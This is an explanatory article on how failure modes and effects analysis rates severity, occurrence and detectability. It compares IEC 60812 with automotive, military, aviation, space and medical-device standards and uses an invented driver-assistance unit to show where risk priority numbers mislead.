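# Severity, Occurrence and Detectability Ratings in Safety Analysis

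## How a failure analysis uses the three ratings

Engineers rate each way a product or process might fail, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen) and detectability (how likely it is to escape notice). These ratings are part of failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a systematic listing of the ways something can fail, with their causes, effects and existing safeguards. The US military developed the method in the 1940s, according to the American Society for Quality's guide *FMEA*. The general international standard is IEC 60812, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard's third edition, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers hardware, software, processes and human action. When a team also ranks the failures by importance, the method is called failure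 modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), though the IEC allows the name FMEA for both.

### From the product to a list of failures

In this invented example, a car has an electronic driver-assistance unit that brakes automatically for pedestrians, shows the driver a camera image during parking, and sounds a warning chime. The unit's failures and ratings are also invented.

A failure analysis begins with choosing a team and setting a boundary. ASQ recommends including people from design, manufacturing, testing, maintenance, purchasing, sales and customer service. The boundary defines what the team analyses, which in the example is the unit and its wiring but not the brakes it commands. IEC's planning stage also includes choosing the criteria for deciding which failures to treat. Criteria are harder to bend later if the team sets them before rating anything.

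The team then divides the item into elements small enough to consider separately, and writes down what each is for. ASQ advises describing each function with a verb followed by a noun, so the unit's functions might be "apply brake", "show image" and "sound warning".

A failure mode is the manner in which an item or process step fails to do what it should. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration*, give the example of a bearing, which may crack or break. The driver-assistance unit has three failure modes worth following:

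- A: the automatic brake does not react to a pedestrian.
- B: the parking camera image is lost.
- C: the warning chime rattles.

ASQ calls this listing the most important activity in the analysis. A failure that nobody lists gets no ratings. Hospitals, which took up FMEA in the early 1990s, provide some evidence of how much a team can miss. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed two teams in an English hospital trust as each analysed the use of two antibiotics, then searched three years of the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds the teams had not listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

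For each failure mode, the team works forward to the effects and back to the causes. ECSS, the body through which European space agencies and industry write common standards, distinguishes two kinds of effect in *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* (2009). The local effect is on the item itself, and the end effect is on the product as a whole. If a loose connector causes failure B, the local effect is that the camera's signal stops, and the end effect is that the driver reverses without a view.

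Under ECSS's rules, an end effect in one analysis becomes a failure mode in the analysis one level up, and the lower analysis's failure modes become causes there. The camera's supplier lists the loose connector as a failure mode and the missing image as its end effect, while the maker of the whole unit lists the missing image as the failure mode and the connector as its cause. A severity rating therefore means little unless the reader knows the level at which the team gave it.

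ECSS also tells analysts to assume that each failure is the only one in the product. This keeps the list to a manageable length, but an FMEA that considers failures one at a time would miss dangerous combinations. For example, a slightly dim camera and a slightly late brake signal might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. For this reason, Shefa and Topcu judge the method poorly suited to failures that arise from unforeseen interactions between components.

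The last step before rating is to list the controls. A control is anything already in place that prevents or detects a failure, such as a locking clip on a connector or a test at the end of the production line. Organisations order these steps differently. IEC lists existing controls before effects and causes, while ASQ has the team rate severity before it looks for causes.

### Rating, acting and rating again

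Severity (S) measures how bad the effect of a failure is. Occurrence (O) measures how often the team expects the failure or its cause. Detectability, or detection (D), measures how likely the controls are to catch a failure in time. A higher number is worse on all three scales, so a higher D means the controls are more likely to miss the failure.

A failure with a "high" detectability rating is hard to detect, which is the opposite of what the phrase means in ordinary speech. In the version of the scale that Quality Magazine prints, a control that is certain to detect the problem gets a 1, and one that is certain not to gets a 10. The scale runs this way so that a high number is bad on all three scales.

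Where a failure mode has several effects, both ASQ and ECSS have the team rate the worst. If the automatic brake ignores a pedestrian, the usual result may be a frightened driver who brakes by hand, but the rating follows the death that could happen. The invented team's worksheet, cut down to its essentials, looks like this:

| Failure mode (invented) | Cause | Existing control | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
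| A: brake does not react to a pedestrian | Software discards a faint camera reading | Track tests with a dummy pedestrian | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| B: parking camera image is lost | Connector works loose | Vibration test on sample units | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C: warning chime rattles | Speaker sits loosely in its housing | Check that the chime sounds | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Failure C has a detection rating of 8 because the factory check tests only whether the chime makes a noise, not whether the noise is pleasant.

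Teams rate failures to decide which to work on first. An analysis can have dozens or hundreds of rows, more than any team can fix at once. IEC says the ranking supports decisions about treatment, and it allows teams to rank by severity alone or to combine severity with other measures. ASQ has teams start with the highest-priority failures. The best-known way to combine the ratings is to multiply them. The product, S × O × D, is called the risk priority number (RPN) and ranges from 1 to 1,000 when each rating ranges from 1 to 10. ECSS also multiplies three ratings for manufacturing and other processes, but it uses four-level scales, so the maximum is 64.

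Ford's *DFMEA* (2008), a draft analysis of a steering system in the files of the US road-safety regulator, has a row for steering that pulls or drifts. The listed cause is a misaligned tie rod end, a joint in the steering linkage that workers set during wheel alignment. Ford's engineers had listed no control for this cause and rated the row 6 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to 336. They recommended a fixture to hold the joint in the right position, and tied its use to the acceptance check at the alignment station. Their new ratings were 6, 2 and 2, which multiply to 24.

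The fixture made the fault rarer and easier to catch, but the severity rating stayed the same because steering that pulls is just as unpleasant as before. Lowering a severity rating usually requires a design change that removes or lessens the effect.

Elsewhere in the same sheet, Ford's engineers listed ten causes for a complete loss of steering control, all with a severity of 10. None had a product above 100, because the engineers rated every cause as rare and most as fairly easy to catch. A steering fault that mainly annoys the customer scored more than three times as high as any of them, so the product alone would put it ahead of them in the order of work. The engineers also acted on several of the loss-of-steering causes, for instance by making a shaft in the steering gear thicker.

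The tie rod row also raises a doubt about when to rate again. When the sheet was last revised, on 9 June, the action was still "open", with a target date of 2 July 2004, so the new ratings may describe the factory as the engineers expected it to be. Under ECSS, analysts first rate the failure again as if the recommendation were already in place. If the result still fails the criteria, they make and rate further recommendations until it passes or they can justify that no further reduction is feasible. Once the change is made, analysts compare the actual result with the forecast and repeat the analysis where the two disagree.

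The car industry's current procedure, which the US and German industry associations published jointly in 2019, has a similar check. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) summarises the procedure's seven steps for the German association. The sixth step, optimization, includes confirming that the actions worked. The analysis continues after that, because a changed design can fail in new ways. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft, calls FMEA "a dynamic and living process" in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026) and says it results in better designs rather than filled-in forms.

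### What kind of numbers the ratings are

Whether it makes sense to multiply the three ratings depends on what kind of scale they use. The usual terms for kinds of scale come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) responded to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that had spent most of the 1930s debating whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and he classified scales by which changes to the numerals leave a scale as useful as before. These changes also determine which calculations are meaningful. If such a change alters a result, the result depends on the choice of numerals and not only on the things being rated.

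A nominal scale uses numerals as names, as in Stevens's example of the numbers on football players. A team could reassign the numbers without losing information, provided no two players share one. One can count the cases and find the most common class, but the sum of two players' numbers has no meaning.

The numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Stevens cites the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral scratches a softer one. Any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed, so 1, 2, 3 could become 1, 5, 90. It is meaningful to say that one rating is greater than another, or to take the median, the middle case when all are in order, but the differences between ratings are not meaningful. On the Mohs hardness scale, diamond is 10, corundum is 9 and topaz is 8, yet the gap in hardness between diamond and corundum is far wider than the gap between corundum and topaz.

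An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with temperature in Celsius or dates on a calendar. Here one can subtract, compare differences and take an average. Ratios still fail. Stevens gives the permitted relabelling as

x′ = ax + b

where a changes the size of the unit and b moves the zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a case of it, with a = 1.8 and b = 32. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and after conversion both are 18 degrees Fahrenheit. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

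A ratio scale has a true zero as well as equal steps. Length, weight and counts are examples. Values on a ratio scale can be relabelled only by multiplying them by a constant, as when converting inches to feet. A plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet. All ordinary arithmetic works, including multiplication and division across different quantities, such as dividing mass by volume to get density.

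The three FMEA ratings seem most like the hardness scale for minerals, which ranks items without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues compare the ratings to a doctor's scores for improvement, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete cure). A 4 is better than a 2 but not twice as good, and the step from 2 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 3. Occurrence is based on the frequency of a failure, which is a ratio quantity, but the rating records only the band that the frequency falls in. In ECSS's example for space hardware, level 2 ends at a probability of one in a thousand and level 4 begins at one in ten, so a rating twice as high represents a probability at least a hundred times as great.

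Read strictly, this rules out multiplying the ratings, and Shebl and colleagues call the practice mathematically flawed. Stevens was less severe. He noted that psychologists averaged ordinal scores all the time, often with fruitful results, and that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson criticize his scheme itself in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that those who rely on it ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. An engineer who accepts their objection can still want to know how unequal the steps of each rating are before trusting a product of three.

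### Three failures with the same number

The invented team multiplies its ratings:

- A, the brake that does not react to a pedestrian: 10 × 4 × 3 = 120
- B, the lost parking image: 6 × 5 × 4 = 120
- C, the rattling chime: 3 × 5 × 8 = 120

Such ties are common. Shebl and colleagues note that 24 combinations of severity, occurrence and detection ratings multiply to 120. They come from four sets of numbers (10, 6, 2; 10, 4, 3; 8, 5, 3; and 6, 5, 4), each in six possible orders. A score of 120 can therefore belong to a minor fault that happens constantly or to a lethal one that rarely happens.

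The three failures have the same RPN, so a team with the money to fix only one of them this month can't use the RPN to choose. But the three may not be equally urgent. Failure A could kill someone, while Failure C will irritate many drivers, and the factory will probably not notice it before they do.

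## What IEC 60812 says, and how it relates to sector documents

IEC 60812 applies to every industry, and its current edition leaves users to define the levels of their own rating scales. Most documents that fix what each number means come from single industries. Some of these documents are older than the standard, and IEC borrowed from them.

### From weapons to cars

The US military issued its first procedure for failure analysis, MIL-P-1629, in November 1949. Its best-known successor, MIL-STD-1629A of November 1980, had four severity categories, from I (catastrophic, such as a death or the loss of the weapon system) to IV (minor, needing only unscheduled maintenance or repair). Lower numbers meant more severe failures, the opposite of most FMEAs today. The standard also had five likelihood levels, from A (frequent) to E (extremely unlikely).

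Analysts who had data on failure rates could calculate a criticality number instead:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t is the operating time, α is the share of the part's failures that take this form, and β is the probability that such a failure causes the loss. Suppose a pump fails twice per million hours, 30% of its failures are leaks, half of all leaks end the mission, and a mission lasts ten hours. Then C = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 10 = 0.000003, so leaks end three missions in every million.

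All four quantities are on ratio scales, so their product means something. The RPN multiplies ratings instead.

MIL-STD-1629A had no detectability rating. Analysts wrote down how the crew or the maintainers would notice a failure, but they did not score it.

Ford introduced the method to car making in the late 1970s, after fuel-tank fires in its Pinto model. Car makers used it on production lines as well as on designs. Inspections on a production line need to catch faulty parts before they leave the plant, and a detection rating estimates how likely they are to do so. In 1993 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors agreed on a joint manual with ratings from 1 to 10 and an RPN. The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an association of vehicle makers and their suppliers, published it. SAE published its own standard, J1739, in July 1994.

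Germany's car industry association, the VDA, had a separate manual with its own rating tables, so a supplier with both American and German customers might have to rate the same failure twice. According to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), the two associations at first planned only to align their tables. They wanted a single document because they expected suppliers to object to two, even if the documents matched. While discussing the tables, they decided to merge the rest of the manuals as well, which led to the AIAG-VDA handbook of 2019.

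### The 2006 and 2018 editions

IEC published the first edition of its standard, the 21-page *Analysis techniques for system reliability*, in 1985 as IEC 812. The number became 60812 when IEC renumbered its publications in 1997.

The second edition, IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), added "the methods used widely in the automotive industry". An annex worked through an RPN for a piece of car electronics, and the main text included one table each for severity, occurrence and detection, which a team in any industry could copy. *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) describes these tables as a ten-level guide to assigning the ratings.

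Even then the levels were not compulsory. In the same edition, IEC called FMEA a flexible tool that users could tailor to their industry or product, and allowed severity levels to differ between systems or between levels of one system.

The third edition replaced the second on 10 August 2018. The bilingual version has 165 pages, up from 93 in 2006. IEC made the main text generic and moved the methods for ranking failures into Annex B. The annex explains how to define a scale and assess likelihood, then gives three ways to combine the results: a criticality matrix (a grid of severity against likelihood), the RPN, and the alternative risk priority number (ARPN), which adds the three ratings and suits logarithmic scales. IEC lists the matrix as a new feature, although the 2006 edition already had one in its main text.

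The main text still has teams identify detection methods and existing controls. Turning that information into a detection rating is now an optional step.

Ciani and colleagues write that the 2018 edition lets designers create their own tables, and they give three reasons for shortening the scales. Failure rates of the parts in a typical system differ by only a few orders of magnitude, so five or fewer occurrence levels are enough to cover them. Many products do not have ten distinguishable degrees of harm, and teams end up grouping neighbouring severity levels in twos and threes. Information about how well faults can be diagnosed is usually incomplete during design, so a short detection scale is preferable too.

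The number of levels can change which failure comes first, though. Take the three failures from the invented driver-assistance unit, which tied at 120, and shorten each ten-level scale to five by merging neighbouring levels, so that 1 and 2 become 1, 3 and 4 become 2, and so on:

- A, the brake that does not react to a pedestrian: 10, 4, 3 becomes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20
- B, the lost parking image: 6, 5, 4 becomes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18
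- C, the rattling chime: 3, 5, 8 becomes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24

The rattling chime is now the top priority and the failure that could kill someone is second, although the product has not changed. The maximum RPN is also now 125 instead of 1,000, so a company that acts on every RPN above 100 would need a new threshold.

### What a claim of compliance covers

IEC drafts its standards under the ISO/IEC Directives, rules it shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Under these rules, the normative parts of a standard set out what it covers and what users are required, advised or permitted to do. The informative parts help people understand and apply the standard.

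In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" a permission. A user who claims conformity has to meet every requirement. An informative annex can include instructions for an optional method, but users don't have to follow them to claim conformity.

All six annexes of IEC 60812:2018, including Annex B, are informative, meaning they set no requirements. A company can therefore claim to follow the standard with ten rating levels or four, and without calculating an RPN or rating detectability. The only other document the standard requires is IEC's vocabulary of dependability terms. The required documents in the 2006 edition included IEC's standards on fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes, and on reliability block diagrams, which show how a system's operation depends on its parts.

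A statement that an analysis "complies with IEC 60812:2018" is about the procedure, such as whether the team set its criteria and documented its work. It gives almost no information about the numbers, so a reader still needs the team's rating tables to interpret an RPN of 120. IEC leaves certification of compliance to independent bodies.

A customer who wants comparable numbers can, for example, write a contract that makes the RPN compulsory and attaches the tables to use. Other standards also refer to IEC 60812, including EN 62282-5-1, a European safety standard for portable fuel cells.

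### Why sectors fix their own levels

The 2018 edition of IEC 60812 states that, as a generic standard, it "does not give specific guidance for safety applications". An analysis that follows it can still form part of a safety case, and two of the informative annexes discuss safety-related control systems. The annexes' examples show how hard it would be to write one set of levels for everybody. They include a coffee-maker, a remote control for a hi-fi, part of a car's airbag, a blood sugar calculator and an automated train control system. A severity scale on which 10 meant many deaths might suit the train control system, but it would put nearly every coffee-maker failure at the bottom.

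In some sectors, a regulator also has to accept the result. Aviation regulators in the US and Europe classify failure conditions by severity and set a maximum likelihood for each class. A catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner must be extremely improbable, which the regulators interpret as less than about once in a billion flight hours. If manufacturers could write their own levels, they could define "improbable" loosely enough for any design to pass. Manufacturers show that they meet this rule, 25.1309 in both the US and European codes, largely by following SAE's ARP4761A (2023), a set of safety assessment methods that includes FMEA.

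In the car industry, customers push for uniform ratings because a vehicle maker buys parts from hundreds of suppliers and wants a severity of 8 to mean the same thing from all of them. SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021), the latest technical revision of J1739, includes rating criteria and takes some of its content from the AIAG-VDA handbook. It distinguishes requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"). Suppliers who deviate need a documented reason and their customer's agreement, in case an auditor asks.

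In medicine, by contrast, companies usually put rating tables in their own procedures, and regulators can ask them to justify the tables. ISO 14971 (2019), the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to estimate the severity and probability of harm, but lets them define the levels and decide which risks are acceptable. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree common rules, gives drug makers similar freedom in its revised guideline Q9, *Quality Risk Management* (2023). The guideline lists FMEA as one possible tool and notes that some tools also take account of the ability to detect harm.

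The US Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-1629A in August 1998, but engineers still use it, and a contract can still require it. The department's current standard practice for system safety, MIL-STD-882E (2012), has fixed levels for severity and probability but no rating for detectability.

| Sector | Main document | Who requires it | Is detectability rated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | IEC 60812:2018 | Nobody, unless a contract, rule or other standard refers to it | Optional |
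| Cars | AIAG-VDA handbook (2019); SAE J1739 | Vehicle makers, through supply contracts | Yes, from 1 to 10 |
| US military | MIL-STD-1629A (cancelled); MIL-STD-882E | The customer, through the contract | No |
| Civil aircraft | SAE ARP4761A | Law requires a safety assessment, and this is a usual way to do it | No |
| European space projects | ECSS's FMEA standard | The customer, through the contract | Only for manufacturing and other processes, from 1 to 4 |
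| Medical devices | ISO 14971 | Law requires risk management, and regulators recognise this standard | Not required |
| Medicines | ICH Q9 | Regulators adopt it as guidance | Optional |

The table shows that a detection rating is more a car industry practice than a general feature of safety analysis. When other sectors consider detection, they often include it in another estimate. An aircraft analyst, for example, asks how long a hidden fault could go unnoticed between inspections. A longer interval makes it more likely that a second fault will occur while the first is still there, so poor detection raises the likelihood estimate and needs no separate score.

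### Which editions are current

IEC 60812:2018 is still in force as of December 2026, and IEC has neither reconfirmed nor replaced it. The responsible committee has decided to leave its contents unchanged until 2029, which IEC calls the stability date. The committee will then reconfirm, withdraw, replace or amend the standard.

Preparations for a revision may already have begun. In its November 2025 news, IEC TC 56 (2025), the committee responsible for the standard, listed IEC 60812 among the documents on which its working group for dependability techniques was "continuing to work", but gave no target date. The list includes a numbered maintenance team for several other standards, such as the one on fault trees, but not for IEC 60812, so the work may be at an early stage.

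The AIAG-VDA handbook appears to be still in its first edition, from June 2019. AIAG (2019) announced completely revised tables for all three ratings, along with the Action Priority method, which replaces the RPN with a table lookup. The publishers' corrections of June 2020, in AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック* (2020), include a new description for level 7 of the detection scale for designs. Level 7 originally described a proven test method used so late in development that a failed test could delay production, but the corrected version describes a new, unproven method used early enough to change the production tools. A detection rating of 7 may therefore refer to different tests in worksheets from 2019 and 2021, so a worksheet should record which version of the table the team used.

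SAE has stopped developing J1739. It stabilized the standard on 7 May 2026, according to the listing for SAE International's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2026), and reissued it with the same status on 25 June. SAE International (2011) defines a stabilized document as one "frozen at the last active revision level", which for J1739 is the January 2021 revision. SAE no longer checks periodically whether such documents are up to date, according to a notice on a brake-rivet standard in DIN Media's sales catalogue, *SAE J-Standards (Ground Vehicle Standards)*. Customers can still require J1739, because stabilizing a standard does not cancel it. SAE International's much older *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967) has had the same status since February 2018.

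SAE's newest document, SAE1025, was issued in January 2026. Like IEC 60812, it applies to any product, process or software. It defines separate analyses for designs, software, product support and manufacturing processes, and includes a quantitative criticality analysis based on calculated or estimated failure rates, as the military's criticality number was in 1980.

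## Severity: how bad the effect is

A severity rating describes how bad the effect of a failure is. The team assigning it assumes that the failure has happened and that no control has stopped it. The occurrence and detectability ratings cover how likely that is. All causes of the same effect therefore share one severity rating. In Ford's steering analysis, for example, ten different causes of lost steering control were all rated 10 for severity.

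Teams do not always rate severity by the effect alone. *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes* (Franceschini and Galetto, 2001) reprints a worksheet for a car's cooling fan from a 1995 book by D. H. Stamatis. In one row, the fan's motor burns out, the car loses its cooling and air conditioning, and the severity is 5. In another, the motor is crooked in its housing, which also results in lost cooling or a burnt-out motor, but the severity is 7. A fan that vibrates and makes a noise is also rated 5. If the rating depends only on the effect, the two cooling failures should have the same number and the noise probably a lower one.

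### Which effect the team rates

The team rates a failure by its end effect rather than its local effect, so a loose connector on a reversing camera gets the rating for reversing without a view. Suppliers often don't know what the end effect will be. A company that makes springs may sell the same spring for seats and brake pedals, and a break that is only a nuisance in a seat is dangerous in a brake pedal.

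The AIAG-VDA tables partly allow for this. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a presentation of the draft tables, shows three columns for the effects of a manufacturing failure: on the plant where it happens, on the plant that receives the part, and on the end user. The headings of the last two columns include the words "when known". AIAG and VDA recommend rating all three and using the highest, and they warn that the end user's rating is not always the highest. Suppose a batch of camera brackets has its holes in the wrong place. The brackets can't go on a car, so no driver will ever see one, but the car plant may lose more than a full shift of production while it waits for new ones, which is rated 8.

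In aviation, companies and the regulator have disagreed about whose injuries count. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote its definitions, the aircraft maker Gulfstream and two trade associations asked it to limit "hazardous" failures to those that harm the aircraft's occupants. The FAA refused in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and kept the word "persons". A failure that gives a mechanic an electric shock, or moves a door while someone is working beside it, therefore counts.

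### Why better controls leave the rating alone

A team that lowers the severity rating because it improved an inspection counts the same improvement twice. Suppose a failure is rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection, for a product of 320. A better test cuts the detection rating to 2 and the product to 80. If the team also cut severity to 5 because customers will now rarely meet the fault, the product would fall to 40, even though a customer who does meet it is hurt just as badly as before.

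To lower severity, a design change must alter what happens after the failure. Suppose a loose connector cuts off a parking camera's signal. One design freezes the last picture on the screen, which may show an empty driveway when there is now a child in it. Another shows a black screen and a warning, so the driver turns around and looks. The connector works loose equally often in both designs, but the effect is less severe in the second.

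Aircraft rules also limit how bad the effect of a failure can be. Under the US rule for airliner brakes, a single failure in the brake system may at most double the distance the aircraft needs to stop. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on safety assessment, accepts this limit as safe enough that such failures need no separate analysis. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design also include limiting the damage a failure can do and controlling the path it takes.

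The FAA does let one kind of control affect the severity class. A manufacturer may consider the crew's ability to notice a failure and respond to it, provided it also considers what happens if they respond late or not at all. An aircraft's severity class therefore already includes some of what a car maker would record under detection.

### The ten automotive levels

The levels below are for design failures and come from VDA QMC's presentation of the 2018 draft. The third column briefly explains the kind of harm at each level.

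| Rating | Effect on the end user | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Affects the safe operation of a vehicle, or the health of people in it or on the road | Injury |
| 9 | Breach of regulations | Legal |
| 8 | Loss of a function essential to normal driving | Lost use |
| 7 | Degradation of a function essential to normal driving | Lost use |
| 6 | Loss of a convenience function | Lost comfort |
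| 5 | Degradation of a convenience function | Lost comfort |
| 4 | Look, sound or feel unacceptable to most customers | Annoyance |
| 3 | Look, sound or feel unacceptable to many customers | Annoyance |
| 2 | Look, sound or feel unacceptable to some customers | Annoyance |
| 1 | No discernible effect | None |

The handbook published in 2019 kept this order but changed some of the wording. It renamed essential functions "primary" and convenience functions "secondary". Levels 4, 3 and 2 now depend on how objectionable the effect is (very, moderately or slightly) rather than on how many customers object. A rattle that a few drivers find very objectionable and nobody else notices could be a 2 under the draft and a 4 under the published text.

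Injury, illegality, lost use and annoyance have no common unit, so the two associations had to decide their order on the scale. Some of the results are debatable. A slightly sluggish engine is a 7, because driving depends on it, while air conditioning that fails in a desert summer is a 6. In the draft's table for manufacturing, level 8 covers effects as different as a production run that may all have to be scrapped, a customer's assembly line that stops for more than a shift, and a car that has lost an essential function. The order matters in practice because the handbook's Action Priority table depends heavily on severity.

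One argument for a single scale is that a company has one budget and must compare these harms somehow. With a written order, every supplier at least compares them the same way. The draft also has an empty column where a company can add examples from its own products, which helps its teams agree on what counts as, say, a convenience function.

The levels have changed before. On the 1995 scale that Franceschini and Galetto reprint, levels 2 to 8 depend largely on how dissatisfied the customer is. Level 9 is for a potentially hazardous failure that develops over time, so that someone can stop the product without a mishap, and level 10 is for a sudden hazardous failure. Breaches of regulations appear at both levels. AIAG's 2008 manual drew a similar line between dangerous failures with warning (9) and without (10). Because warning is a form of detection, these older scales mixed some detectability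 into severity. In the current handbook, every danger to people is a 10, and 9 is only for breaches of regulations.

### Military, electronic and aviation classes

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) has four severity categories, with 1 the worst. Each category covers three kinds of harm, and an effect falls into a category if it reaches the threshold for any one of them.

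| Category | Injury or illness | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3, Marginal | At least one lost work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
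| 4, Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Naming the three kinds of harm makes a category easier to understand, but the category number alone doesn't show which kind produced it. The money thresholds also go out of date. The department raised the dollar values when this edition replaced MIL-STD-882D in 2012. The threshold for a catastrophic loss, which had been $1 million since 2000, rose to $10 million, so a $5 million accident went from catastrophic to critical. US consumer prices had risen by only about a third in those years, so the increase far exceeded inflation.

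ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), part of the ISO 26262 series on faults in car electronics, covers only injury. ISO has marked the text for revision. Its four classes are:

- S0: no injuries
- S1: light and moderate injuries
- S2: severe and life-threatening injuries, with survival probable
- S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, and fatal injuries

ISO ties the classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the most severe, usually fatal). For example, an event is rated S3 if the probability of an injury graded 5 or 6 is more than 10%.

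ISO also has teams rate an event in a particular driving situation. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. The same fault in a well-lit car park would be a different event, probably with a lower class. An FMEA, by contrast, has one row for the headlights, with one severity rating.

The makers of the invented driver-assistance unit might well need both analyses, but they could not convert one set of ratings into the other. A collision that bruises someone is S1 in the ISO classes and one that kills is S3, but both are a 10 in the handbook. Nearly every effect rated 1 to 9 in the handbook is S0, because nobody gets hurt. If the car maker fitted a softer bonnet that turned most pedestrian deaths into broken legs, the ISO class for failure A might fall, but its FMEA severity would stay at 10.

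In aviation, the FAA uses five severity classes, which describe the effects on the aircraft, the flight crew, and everyone else on board.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety | Inconvenience | No extra work |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work |
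| Hazardous | Greatly reduced safety margins | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Too distressed or busy to do the job reliably |
| Catastrophic | Normally the loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation |

The crew column has no equivalent on the other scales. An overloaded pilot is not yet harmed but may fail to cope with the next problem, and the FAA counts that reduced capacity as part of the effect. The FAA scale does not include financial loss, so a fault that ruins an expensive component without reducing safety margins is rated as having no safety effect.

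### One death or many

Most of these scales give one death the same rating as many. The car industry's table doesn't even separate injury from death, because any effect on health is a 10. On the military scale, a single death puts an accident in category 1, along with the loss of a ship and its whole crew. ISO has teams consider the harm to each person at risk, so a collision that could kill one pedestrian and one that could kill a busload of people are both S3.

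FAA guidance defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, so a failure that kills one passenger is hazardous and one that kills two is catastrophic. The difference matters to the manufacturer because a hazardous failure condition may occur about once in ten million flight hours, but a catastrophic one must be a hundred times rarer, and no single failure may cause it.

Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected that any death should be classed as catastrophic. The FAA rejected the change because it would conflict with its own earlier findings, industry practice and the European definition. These are reasons to keep definitions stable, which is useful when aircraft need approval on both sides of the Atlantic, but they don't address whether one death is less catastrophic than two.

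The flight crew are an exception. ASTM's (2021) standard for small aircraft counts the death or incapacitation of one flight crew member as catastrophic. That person may be the only one who can land the aircraft.

The FAA makes no further distinction past two deaths. This matters little to an aircraft maker, because every catastrophic failure already has to meet the strictest limit. It matters more to a team that uses severity to decide what to fix first, because the rating can't rank failures that have all reached the top level.

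### A rare death from a harmless failure

When the parking image disappears, most drivers look over their shoulder and carry on, but very occasionally someone is behind the car and could be hit. The invented team rated this failure 6, for the loss of a convenience function. A team that followed ASQ or ECSS in rating the worst effect would have to consider a 10.

Rating the typical effect leaves rare deaths off the worksheet, so MIL-STD-1629A, the 1980 military procedure, had analysts use the worst consequence that could ultimately follow. But almost any failure can lead to a death through a long enough chain of events. The rattling chime could distract a driver, who could then hit a cyclist. A team that accepted such chains would rate almost everything 10, and teams already tend to rate severity too high.

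Many analysts rate the worst credible effect, so they must decide what is credible. MIL-STD-882D, the 2000 edition of the system safety standard, referred to the most reasonable credible mishap. The FAA has manufacturers combine aggravating circumstances, such as bad weather and a long diversion, only if the manufacturers expect them to occur together. ISO's 10% threshold is the most definite of these rules. If one event in fifty of a certain kind kills someone and the rest do no harm, the chance of injury is 2%, which is below the threshold, so the event is S0.

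That is less lenient than it may seem, because ISO's threshold applies to an event that has already occurred in a dangerous situation. ISO's method separately rates how often drivers are in that situation and whether they can avoid the harm. An FMEA has no such ratings, so a team that pairs the worst effect with the frequency of the failure can exaggerate the risk enormously. Suppose the image fails in one car in a hundred, and one failure in 100,000 leads to an injury. A severity of 10 with an occurrence rating for "one in a hundred" would indicate a serious hazard, but the actual rate is one injury in ten million cars.

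The team could instead write two rows, one for the common nuisance and one for the rare injury, each with its own severity and frequency. The military's criticality number made the same distinction with the factor β, the probability that a failure leads to a given effect. Two rows take longer to fill in, and the team may not have an estimate of how often the injury follows. Even a rough estimate is better than hiding the injury or treating it as routine.

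### A breach of law that hurts nobody

US rules require every new car to have a label showing, among other things, the month and year of manufacture. If a printer puts the wrong month on the label, nobody gets hurt and the car drives normally. In the handbook's table this error has a severity of 9, one level above a car that won't start.

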